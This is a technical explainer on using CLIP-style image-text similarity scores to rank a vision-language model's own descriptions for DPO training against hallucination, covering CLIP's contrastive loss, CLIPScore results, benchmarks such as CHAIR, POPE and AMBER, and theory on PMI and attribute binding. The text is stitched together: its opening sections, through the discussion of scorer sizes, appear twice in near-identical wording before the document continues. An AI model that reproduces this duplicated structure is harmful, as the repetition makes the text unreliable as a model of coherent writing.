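# CLIP-style image-text scorers as a source of preferences for reducing hallucination in vision-language models

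## How a similarity score becomes a training preference

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question. These models often hallucinate, meaning they write text that contradicts the image or asserts something the image does not show. One remedy that takes little compute uses a second, much smaller model such as CLIP, which takes an image and a piece of text and returns a single number for how well they match. The larger model writes several descriptions of an image, CLIP scores each one, and further training makes the high-scoring descriptions more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The main examples are two methods from 2024, CLIP-DPO and Calibrated Self-Rewarding. Below, "policy" refers to the large model being trained, and "contrastive scorer" refers to the small model that rates its output.

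### CLIP and its score

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with two encoders that work separately until the last step. The image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder, which accepts at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words), does the same for the caption. The model then maps both lists into a shared space, using a linear layer for each, and scales the resulting vectors to length one. The dot product of the two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This cosine, often multiplied by 100, is the CLIP score.

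The training data are images from the web with the text that accompanied them, 400 million pairs in all. Each step takes a batch of N pairs and computes all N × N cosines between its images and its texts. Only N of those belong to true pairs. The loss treats every image as a multiple-choice question over the N texts, and every text as a multiple-choice question over the N images:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

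Here s_ij is the cosine between image i and text j, and τ is a temperature that sets how sharply the loss separates nearby cosines. Lowering the loss pulls true pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image is compared with its own text and 32,767 wrong ones, and random guessing would give a loss of about 10.4. They let training adjust τ but capped the resulting multiplier on the cosines at 100. At that limit, a cosine of 0.30 against one of 0.28 gives odds of about 7 to 1, so even small gaps between CLIP scores can still matter.

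Almost all the wrong texts in a batch belong to quite different images, so a scorer can usually pick out the right text by checking roughly which things it names. This is one suspected cause of bag-of-words behaviour, where a scorer rates a caption by the concepts it names and largely ignores how the caption combines them. SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, keeps the separate image and text encoders but changes the loss.

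The step from training objective to caption judge came within months. Researchers had mostly graded machine captions by comparing their wording with reference texts, meaning captions that people had written for the same image. References cost money, and a correct caption in unusual words does badly against them. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, dropped the references altogether. They passed the image and the candidate caption through CLIP and computed

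CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0).

The observed cosines ranged from about 0 to about 0.4 and were never negative, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches them to a range of roughly 0 to 1. The score could in theory reach 2.5, as *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes, but real captions score far below that.

CLIPScore matched human judgments surprisingly well for a metric that uses no reference captions. On a set of 17,000 expert ratings of captions, its rank correlation with the human grades was 51.2 (100 is perfect agreement), compared with 44.9 for SPICE and 43.9 for CIDEr, two standard metrics that use references. Hessel and colleagues also tested captions with one noun phrase swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time, where guessing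 would give 50%.

A less quoted result in the CLIPScore paper is probably more relevant to training a policy. The test used pairs of captions for which people had already voted on the better one. When both captions were written by people and one was wrong, CLIPScore agreed with the majority 99.3% of the time. Agreement fell to 70.4% when both were machine-written, and to 56.5%, close to chance, when both were written by people and correct. A policy's candidate descriptions most resemble the machine-written pairs, for which the score is informative but quite noisy.

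Dataset builders use the same score to filter data. LAION, a public collection of billions of image-text pairs from the web, keeps a pair only if its cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) found that a CLIP model's accuracy at classifying images did not predict how well it filtered data. A model about 30% worse than OpenAI's on ImageNet, the standard classification test, could filter just as well. The scorer in CLIP-DPO comes from the same work. It is a large CLIP model, ViT-H/14, which Fang and colleagues trained on data selected by a much smaller model. It reached 84.4% on ImageNet, but given their finding, that is weak evidence of how well it judges captions.

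### Where the policy's hallucinations come from

A vision-language model usually joins a vision encoder to a large language model through a small connecting module, which converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside those for words. LLaVA-1.5, the open model that most of the studies use, takes its vision encoder from CLIP (the ViT-L/14 version) and its language model from Vicuna. Developers typically train the connecting module first, so that its output suits the language model, and then fine-tune the model on images with instructions and answers. They often keep the vision encoder frozen throughout.

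The language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the image, the prompt and everything written so far. By the middle of a long description, it has a lot of its own text to rely on. Captioning systems also relied on preceding text before large language models existed. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that captioned a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. A separate model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" as the most likely next word, while a model given only the image did not have it among its top predictions. Among the systems compared, those that hallucinated more tended to make the errors that a language model would predict.

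Larger models have the same problem. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested four contemporary models on COCO, a standard set of annotated everyday photographs. Nearly half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in the dataset. In photographs containing a dining table, close to 60% were among the ten objects that most often appear with dining tables. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, found that hallucinated objects cluster in the middle and later parts of a response, and they suspect that early errors lead to later ones. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, attribute hallucination to a misalignment between the vision encoder and the language model, in which knowledge from the training text overrides the image. They add that this can happen even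 when the language model is factually reliable and the vision encoder is good.

Hallucinations come in several types, and the types matter because a scorer may catch one and miss another. Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-DPO*, illustrate them with a photograph of a black dog in an orange vest, standing on grass. They had GPT-4 write false versions of a correct caption:

- An existence error invents an object: there is a small orange ball near the dog's feet.
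- An attribute error gives a real object a wrong property: the dog is dark brown.
- A relation error puts real objects in a wrong arrangement or interaction: the dog is sitting on the grass.

The line between attribute and relation errors is not quite fixed. Wang and colleagues, whose benchmark many of the training studies use, class what an animal is doing as an attribute, along with colour, shape and number, and reserve "relation" for whether two objects are in direct contact. If a model described a standing dog as sitting, they would count that as an attribute error.

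### Why a smaller model might still help

The scorers are small. The image encoder has 304 million parameters in ViT-L/14 and 632 million in ViT-H/14, according to *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, a 2022 study of openly trained CLIP models.

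## How a similarity score becomes a training preference

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question. These models often hallucinate, meaning they write text that contradicts the image or asserts something the image does not show. One inexpensive remedy uses a second, much smaller model such as CLIP, which takes an image and a piece of text and returns a single number for how well they match. The larger model writes several descriptions of an image, CLIP scores each one, and further training makes the high-scoring descriptions more probable relative to the low-scoring ones. The main examples are two methods from 2024, CLIP-DPO and Calibrated Self-Rewarding. Below, "the policy" is the large model being trained, and "the contrastive scorer" is the small model that rates its output.

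### CLIP and its score

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes its two encoders, which work separately until the last step. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a caption of at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words). A linear layer for each encoder then maps its list into a shared space, where CLIP scales both vectors to length one. Their dot product is then the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This cosine, often multiplied by 100, is the CLIP score.

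The training data are 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Each step takes a batch of N pairs and computes all N × N cosines between its images and its texts. Only N of those belong to true pairs. The loss treats every image as a multiple-choice question over the N texts, and every text as a multiple-choice question over the N images:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

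Here s_ij is the cosine between image i and text j, and τ is a temperature that sets how sharply the loss separates nearby cosines. Lowering the loss raises the cosines of true pairs relative to those of mismatched pairs. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so the loss compares the right text for each image with 32,767 wrong ones, and blind guessing would give a loss of about 10.4. They let training adjust τ but capped the resulting multiplier on the cosines at 100. At that limit, even a small gap between CLIP scores can matter, since cosines of 0.30 and 0.28 give odds of about 7 to 1 in favor of the higher one.

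Almost all the wrong texts in a batch belong to quite different pictures, so a text that names roughly the right things will usually score higher than they do. This is one suspected cause of bag-of-words behaviour, where a scorer rates a caption by which concepts it names and largely ignores how it combines them. SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP, keeps the two separate encoders but changes the loss.

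The step from training objective to caption judge came within months. Researchers had mostly graded machine captions by comparing their wording with reference texts, meaning captions that people had written for the same image. References cost money, and a correct caption in unusual words does badly against them. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, dropped the references altogether. They passed the image and the candidate caption through CLIP and computed

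CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0).

Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine. Their values ran from about 0 to about 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 only stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes that the theoretical maximum is 2.5, which is far above the scores Hessel and colleagues obtained.

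On a set of 17,000 expert ratings of captions, CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 51.2 with the human grades (100 would be perfect agreement). Two standard metrics, SPICE and CIDEr, reached only 44.9 and 43.9, even though they use reference captions and CLIPScore does not. Hessel and colleagues also tested captions with one noun phrase swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". CLIPScore ranked the true caption higher 87.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

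A less prominent CLIPScore result is probably more relevant to training a policy. The test used pairs of captions for which people had already voted on the better one. When people had written both captions and one was wrong, CLIPScore agreed with the majority 99.3% of the time. Agreement fell to 70.4% when a machine had written both, and to 56.5% when both were correct human captions, which is not much better than chance. A policy's own candidate descriptions most resemble the machine-written pairs, for which the score is informative but quite noisy.

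Dataset builders use the same score to filter data. LAION, a public collection of billions of image-text pairs from the web, keeps only pairs whose cosine similarity is above a threshold. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) found that a CLIP model's accuracy at classifying images did not predict how well it filtered data. A model about 30% worse than OpenAI's on ImageNet, the standard classification test, could filter just as well. The scorer in CLIP-DPO comes from the same work. It is a large CLIP model, ViT-H/14, which Fang and colleagues trained on data filtered by a much smaller model. Given the paper's finding, the large model's 84.4% accuracy on ImageNet is weak evidence of how well it judges captions.

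### Where the policy's hallucinations come from

A typical vision-language model connects a vision encoder to a large language model through a small module, which converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process alongside those for words. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used as a policy in both CLIP-DPO and Calibrated Self-Rewarding, uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 vision encoder and the Vicuna language model. Developers typically train the connecting module first, so that the language model can use the encoder's output, and then fine-tune the model on images with instructions and answers, often leaving the vision encoder frozen.

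The language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the image, the prompt and all the text before it, which grows as the description gets longer. This dependence on earlier text was already causing errors before large language models. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, describe a system that captioned a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork" when there was no fork. A separate model that worked only from the preceding words had "fork" among its top predictions, while a model that worked only from the image did not. Across the systems they compared, those that hallucinated more tended to make the errors a language model would predict.

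Larger models have the same problem. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested four models of that year on COCO, a standard set of annotated everyday photographs. Nearly half of the objects the models invented were among the ten most common in the dataset. In photographs containing a dining table, close to 60% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that invented objects cluster in the middle and later parts of a response, and suggests that early errors may lead to later ones. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to a misalignment between image and text, in which knowledge from the training text overrides the picture. The paper adds that this can happen even when the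 language model is factually reliable and the vision encoder is good.

Hallucinations come in several types, and a scorer may catch one and miss another. Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-DPO*, illustrate them with a photograph of a black dog in an orange vest, standing on grass. They had GPT-4 write false versions of a correct caption:

- An existence error invents an object: there is a small orange ball near the dog's feet.
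- An attribute error gives a real object a wrong property: the dog is dark brown.
- A relation error puts real objects in a wrong arrangement or interaction: the dog is sitting on the grass.

The boundaries between these error types are not quite firm. In their benchmark, which CLIP-DPO uses, Wang and colleagues class what an animal is doing as an attribute, along with colour, shape and number, and reserve "relation" for whether two objects are in direct contact. Under their scheme, the sitting dog would more naturally count as an attribute error.

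### Why a smaller model might still help

*Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), a study of openly trained CLIP models, lists 304 million parameters for the ViT-L/14 image encoder and 632 million for the ViT-H/14 image encoder. With their text encoders, the models total roughly 0.4 and 1 billion. The policies in CLIP-DPO range from 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 at 7 and 13 billion. The largest of these policies is about thirty times the size of a ViT-L/14 scorer, and the smallest is less than twice the size of the ViT-H/14 that ranked its training captions. All of these policies date from 2023 and early 2024, and current models are far stronger.

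One reason a small scorer might be able to correct a larger model is that judging a caption is easier than writing one. When Radford and colleagues designed CLIP, they first trained a network to predict the words of each caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted which words occur but ignored their order. Matching images with captions instead of predicting words made learning another four times more efficient. A scorer ranks finished texts and never has to produce the next word, so it has less occasion to add an object, such as a fork, that isn't in the image.

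The other part is the amount of training data. OpenAI's CLIP trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and the ViT-H/14 of Fang and colleagues processed 39 billion samples, counting repeats. Ouali and colleagues drew their images from a pool of 2.9 million, the same pool used to fine-tune their MobileVLM-v2 policies.

That argument is good but has limits. Some policies have already trained on many image-text pairs. Qwen-VL, another open model from 2023, used 1.4 billion in pre-training, more than the original CLIP. LLaVA-1.5 already contains a CLIP vision encoder, so it has part of the benefit of CLIP's 400 million pairs before any scoring begins. It lacks CLIP's text encoder, which learned which words go with which image features. If such a policy learns anything from a scorer, it is presumably about that link. The scorer can hardly supply visual detail that its own image encoder discards.

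### From two scores to a training step

Suppose the policy writes two descriptions of the dog. One is accurate, the other adds the orange ball, and the scorer gives them 31.0 and 28.5 (invented figures). The first becomes the chosen response and the second the rejected one, forming a preference pair. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues devised it for language models in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

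Earlier methods first fitted a reward model to human choices, then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward. A penalty kept the policy from drifting too far from a reference model, normally the policy before this training. The reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry assumption that response w is preferred to response l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

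Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the penalised problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response y to a prompt x by exp(r/β), then divides by a constant Z(x) so that everything sums to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference of their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that involves no reward model at all:

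$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

For a vision-language model, x is simply the image and the text prompt together.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero, the modelled preference probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some steps, the log-probability of the accurate description has risen by 2 while that of the description with the ball has fallen by 3. The margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the probability that the accurate description wins is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. The pair's weight in the next update also drops from 0.50 to 0.38, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that are still in the wrong order. With β at 0.3, the same movement would have given a probability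 of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to its starting point, because there is less loss left to remove by moving further.

The CLIP scores only determine which response in each pair is preferred. They don't appear in the formula, so a pair with nearly equal scores counts as much as one with very different scores, unless someone filters the pairs beforehand. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the accurate description had become less likely by 1 and the other by 6, the margin would still be 0.5.

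The formula also gives the policy no information about why one response won. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Beyond Hallucinations* with HA-DPO, a more expensive way of making pairs. They gave GPT-4 a policy's description along with detailed human annotations of the image, and had it write a corrected version to serve as the chosen response. The chosen texts were then in GPT-4's style and the rejected ones in the policy's. Training on these pairs damaged the policy's fluency so badly that it repeated the same word or sentence over and over. They fixed this by having GPT-4 rewrite both responses. Ranking a policy's own descriptions with CLIP avoids this difference in style, since the policy wrote both texts, and it avoids GPT-4's fees. But the policy can still learn any other trait that happens to go with a high CLIP score.

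### CHAIR, POPE and AMBER

Most of the evidence comes from three measures of hallucination. The oldest is CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues, which checks the objects in a caption against a list of what the image contains. It has two versions, and lower is better for both:

- CHAIR_I is the share of all mentioned objects that are absent from the image.
- CHAIR_S is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object.

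In one example, a system describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image contains no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIR_I for this caption is 0.33, and the caption counts in full towards CHAIR_S. The original version of CHAIR covers only the 80 object types annotated in COCO, plus synonyms, so it would miss an invented lamp post.

CHAIR scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Li and colleagues asked the same models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". LLaVA's CHAIR_S rose from 32.7% to 62.7% and mPLUG-Owl's from 25.4% to 76.8%, largely, it seems, because both models gave longer answers to the second prompt. Figures from two papers are comparable only if the prompt and the length limit match. The metric is still in use, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

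Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a steadier alternative that tests only for existence errors. Instead of writing captions, the model answers questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. The absent objects are random, popular (common across the dataset) or adversarial (often found with objects in the image). *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the full benchmark as 500 images from each of three datasets, with six questions per image for each kind of absent object, or 27,000 questions in all. The equal split exposes models that tend to answer "yes". In 2023 the original LLaVA answered "yes" to about 95% of the questions in the set with random absent objects, and so got only 54% right. Recent work still uses POPE, though sometimes only part of it. *Logit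 Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, reports results only for the popular questions.

AMBER, from Wang and colleagues, has both a captioning part and a yes-or-no part, on 1,004 images that people annotated for 337 types of object. The captioning part reports a version of CHAIR_I averaged over responses, and also coverage, the share of the objects really in the image that the response mentions. The yes-or-no part asks about existence, attributes and relations. Its F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms, treats "no" as the answer to detect, so a model that agrees with everything does badly. A combined score joins the two parts:

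AMBER score = (100 − CHAIR + F1) / 2

LLaVA-1.5 7B, with a CHAIR of 7.8 and an F1 of 74.7, gets a combined score of 83.5. The benchmark tests for attribute and relation errors only in its yes-or-no questions, so a caption that calls a black dog brown is not penalized. About 12% of the questions are about relations.

The combined AMBER score leaves out coverage, which is a real weakness. A model that answered every prompt with "A dog." would have an excellent CHAIR on dog photographs. Wang and colleagues cut responses off at various lengths and found that hallucination and coverage both rise as the text gets longer, so training that shortens a model's responses will tend to lower its CHAIR even if the model is no more accurate. In the comparison that Ouali and colleagues report, HA-DPO improved LLaVA-1.5 7B's CHAIR from 7.8 to 7.2 and its AMBER score from 83.5 to 86.7, but coverage fell from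 51.0% to 33.6%, meaning the model mentioned about a third fewer of the objects in the images.

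## What theory says a contrastive score can reward

Some of what a CLIP score can reward follows from the training loss alone. The loss uses captions of other images as the wrong captions for each image, and this choice determines what the score estimates.

### What the score estimates

Take an image x and N captions. One comes from p(c|x), the distribution of captions that accompany that image. The others come from p(c), the distribution of captions over the whole dataset. Beforehand, each caption is equally likely to be the right one. If caption i is right, the probability of getting this particular set is p(c_i|x) times the product of p(c_k) over all the other captions. Divide that by the product of p(c_k) over all N captions, which is the same whichever one is right, and what remains is p(c_i|x)/p(c_i). Bayes' rule then gives

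$$P(i\text{ is right}) = \frac{p(c_i|x)/p(c_i)}{\sum_k p(c_k|x)/p(c_k)}$$

The scorer's own probability for caption i has the same shape, with e^(s_i/τ) in place of the ratio. A cross-entropy loss is lowest when the two probabilities agree, so a perfectly trained scorer satisfies

$$\frac{s(x,c)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(c|x)}{p(c)} + \text{constant}$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the caption. It is positive when the caption is more common for this image than in general. *OODBench* (2026) gives the same derivation and points out that the constant, which may depend on the image, does not affect the ranking of captions for the same image.

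This derivation covers only the image-to-text half of CLIP's loss, but *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) restates a proof that the full two-way loss has the same optimum. SigLIP's loss classifies each image-text pair separately as matching or not, and *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that this kind of binary loss also leads to PMI. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP therefore does not change the target. Any real scorer only approximates this target, because its score must be the cosine of two fairly low-dimensional vectors.

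PMI is a sensible thing to want from a judge of hallucinations. It equals log p(c|x) − log p(c), and the second term removes the credit a caption would get just for being a common thing to write. Adding a phrase d to a caption c changes the PMI by

$$\log\frac{p(d|x,c)}{p(d|c)}$$

Suppose 20% of captions about a plate of broccoli mention a fork, but only 1% do when the picture has no fork (invented figures). Adding "and a fork" to the caption of a forkless plate then lowers the PMI by 3.0, which is equivalent to a drop of 0.03 in cosine similarity at CLIP's maximum multiplier of 100. An ideal contrastive score would therefore penalise this error, which a policy that relies on its language model is prone to make.

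But the ratio measures how strongly text and image are associated in web captions, not whether the text is true. If people write "on a lovely afternoon" equally often whatever the picture shows, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the phrase doesn't change the score whether it is true or false.

### When a true and a false caption tie

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, build a small model of this problem. Each caption has a topic and is either correct or incorrect, and the share of correct captions is the same for every topic and every image. Say that share is 80%, that 10% of the captions for a certain dog photograph have the topic "dog on grass", and that 0.1% of all captions do. The scores then come out as follows:

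| Caption on the topic | Probability for this image | Probability in the whole dataset | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.080 | 0.0008 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Incorrect | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 100 | 4.6 |

The 80% and the 20% cancel, and the two captions tie.

Now replace the wrong captions from other images with edited copies. Each training pair consists of an original caption and a version with its correctness flipped, and the original always counts as the better one. That label is right 80% of the time. If Δ is the correct caption's score minus the incorrect one's, the average loss is

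$$-0.8\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.2\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is lowest when σ(Δ) = 0.8, so Δ = log 4 ≈ 1.39. The correct caption scores higher even though one in five originals was wrong, and it does so whenever more than half the originals are correct.

Both cases fit a more general result, Proposition 1 of the paper. For a Bradley-Terry-style pairwise loss, the best score is the log-ratio between a caption's probability under the real data and its probability under the process that makes the negatives. If that process takes another image's caption, the best score is again PMI. The proposition doesn't cover comparisons between a caption and its own edit, which make up one in eight comparisons in Li and colleagues' training batches, so those need the separate worked model. Anyone designing negatives should be aware that a scorer will learn every difference between the two sides, including length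 and authorship. Its score will reflect how much a text differs from edited captions, with no term for how wrong the text is.

The tie depends on the strong assumption that a caption's correctness has nothing to do with the image, which is false for many errors. Suppose half of all dog photographs show black dogs, half show brown ones, and captions get the colour right 80% of the time. "Black dog" and "brown dog" are then equally common overall, at 0.0005 each. For a photograph of a black dog, their probabilities are 0.08 and 0.02, which gives ratios of 160 and 40. The PMI gap is again log 4, even though no captions were edited. A perfectly trained CLIP would therefore separate these two, and the tie only applies to mistakes that are equally common whatever the picture. The theory is more discouraging about how close ordinary training brings a scorer to that perfect state.

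### Why training may stop at a bag of words

*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) attributes CLIP's poor compositional understanding to the rarity of hard negatives in training batches, meaning wrong captions that differ from the right one in a single fact. For a picture of a red car next to a blue dog, a random batch will almost never contain "a blue car and a red dog", so checking for the words "red", "car", "blue" and "dog" is enough to pick the right caption.

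Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, quantifies how little binding, the tying of each attribute to the right object, lowers the contrastive loss. Lo compares any scorer with a bag-of-words version that gives every caption the average score of all captions with the same words. The bag-of-words version does worse mainly when a wrong caption reuses the right caption's words. It can then only guess, which adds at most log 2, or 0.69, to the loss. If one wrong caption in a thousand is like that, binding lowers the average loss by at most 0.0007, plus a term that is tiny when captions with other words are easy to reject. Even getting binding exactly backwards raises the loss very little, because the penalty is roughly the rate of swapped captions times the average margin.

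Lo's bound assumes one wrong caption per comparison. CLIP compares thousands at once, so a comparison is more likely to include a caption that reuses the right words in a wrong arrangement. If one caption in ten million does this, about 0.3% of comparisons at CLIP's batch size would contain one. Even then, binding would lower the loss by only about 0.002, compared with a loss of 10.4 for blind guessing.

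Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) make the shortcut argument more formally in *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens*. A good text encoder should give "a white cat and a black dog play" and "a black dog and a white cat play" the same vector. It can do that by treating the words in matching positions as interchangeable, but then "a white dog and a black cat play" also gets that vector. Chen and colleagues prove that text encoders with this fault can reach the same training optimum as encoders without it. They prove the same for encoders that miss replaced words ("the grass on a horse") and added ones ("no flowers").

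It is hard to see how that can hold exactly if the false caption also appears in training with its own picture, because the caption would then need two vectors and the encoder gives it only one. Lo finds that the true optimum binds, in line with the PMI derivation, but that its advantage over not binding is minute. Chen and colleagues' evidence from real encoders also suggests partial blindness. They measured how separable captions are from their edited versions on a scale from 0 to 2. Separability was between 0.98 and 1.06 without training on such edits, and between 1.84 and 1.91 with it. On the usual definition of that scale, a value of 1 means a classifier could still tell the two apart three times out of four.

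The strict shortcut argument explains a scorer's failures only on captions that rearrange the right words. An invented orange ball, a brown dog in place of a black one and a sitting dog in place of a standing one all change the words, so even a bag-of-words scorer could in principle catch them. A weaker version of the argument does apply to the wrong colour and the wrong posture. Once "dog", "orange vest" and "grass" have given the right caption 99.9% of the probability, only about 0.001 of loss remains from which the scorer can learn colour or posture. The theory therefore predicts a rough order of difficulty, with invented objects easiest to detect, single wrong attributes harder, and swapped attributes or reversed relations hardest.

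### Whether the geometry rules it out

If weak incentives were the whole problem, better negatives would fix it. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that nothing could, because one shared space with cosine similarity can't hold all the necessary distinctions. They set aside what any particular network learns and ask whether any placement of unit vectors could meet four requirements:

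- **Content.** An image is closer to captions naming its objects than to captions naming absent ones, and images of the same object stay close together.
- **Binding.** Images with the same objects and attributes in different pairings have different vectors.
- **Space.** Images with the same objects in different places or relations have different vectors, and sharing a location or relation brings images closer.
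- **Negation.** "Not x" is further from "x" than any other text is, and two negations are closer to each other than the two things they negate.

Their conclusion is that a space meeting the first requirement can't meet any of the others.

The proof for binding has two steps. The vector for an image of two objects should be close to both objects' vectors and far from all the rest, so Kang and colleagues pick the vector that maximises the first two cosines minus the sum of the others. If the vectors of all objects together roughly cancel out, the winner is the sum of the two objects' vectors, scaled to length one. Next, they write an object with an attribute as the object's vector plus a little of the attribute's. An image of a red cube and a blue sphere then has the same vector as its opposite:

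(cube + red) + (sphere + blue) = (cube + blue) + (sphere + red)

The weak point in the argument is the word "maximises". The content requirement is only that present objects outrank absent ones, and many vectors meet it without being the best. For example, an image vector can be the sum of perpendicular unit vectors for cube, sphere, red and blue, plus half a unit in a fifth perpendicular direction for one pairing of colours and shapes, or minus half a unit for the other. After scaling, the two images have a cosine of 0.88 instead of 1. A caption with the same vector as its image beats the swapped caption by 0.12, while "cube" still has a cosine of 0.49 with both images and "cone" has 0, so the content and binding requirements are both met. Kang and colleagues checked that adding random noise doesn't restore the distinction, but a component learned in training needn't be random.

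The other two proofs have similar gaps. In the spatial proof, Kang and colleagues require one image's vector to lean towards two others, and conclude that leaning towards one means leaning away from the other. This conclusion again comes from maximising a sum, this time over three captions. It doesn't hold in general, since an arrow pointing north-east leans towards both north and east. For negation, they deduce that "not x" must point in exactly the opposite direction to "x", but all their stated requirements can be met without this. Suppose all negations share a direction n, perpendicular to everything else, and "not x" is n − x scaled to length one. Its cosine is then −0.71 with "x" and 0 with an unrelated "y". Two negations have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, while the things they negate have a cosine of 0.

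Lo reaches the same conclusion for objects and attributes, with a proper proof. Under Lo's formulation of the requirements, suitable vectors exist in as few as 2k dimensions for scenes with k object-attribute pairs, and CLIP models have hundreds. Lo also considers a subtler limit on how far apart the vectors for a caption and its swapped version can be, which arises because most rewordings preserve the meaning, so captions that use the same words should mostly have similar vectors. Across the text encoders of 18 models, including CLIP variants and SigLIP, the actual distance was only 25% to 35% of this limit, so there seems to be plenty of room to move them further apart. NegCLIP, which was trained on swapped captions, had the highest figure.

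The first step of the proof by Kang and colleagues is roughly true of trained CLIP models, though. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) approximated CLIP's vectors for simple two-object scenes by adding one vector per object. The sums explained at least 90% of the variance in the text vectors and 75% to 84% in the image vectors. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) found that the text encoders of vision-language models combine words by addition almost as cleanly as Word2Vec, an older method with one fixed vector per word.

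An embedding that adds object vectors together can still preserve binding, meaning which colour goes with which shape, provided that the vector for "red cube" is more than red plus cube. Uselis and colleagues found that this is roughly true of CLIP. A simple classifier trained on the image vectors alone, or on the text vectors alone, can recover the binding. But the rule that combines a colour and a shape into an object vector varies from one combination to the next. The two encoders therefore have no common rule, so the binding information doesn't align when a cosine compares image with text.

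They then trained small two-encoder models from scratch on synthetic scenes. With enough combinations in the training data, the models learned to bind colours and shapes that never appeared together in it. The successful models combined concepts by something like multiplication, which preserves the pairing. Suppose red = 2, blue = 3, cube = 5 and sphere = 7. Adding all four numbers gives 17 whichever colour goes with which shape, but multiplying within each object and then adding gives 10 + 21 = 31 for a red cube and a blue sphere, and 15 + 14 = 29 for a blue cube and a red sphere. These results are good evidence that geometry doesn't make binding impossible for such models, though we can infer little from toy scenes about how much data real photographs would need.

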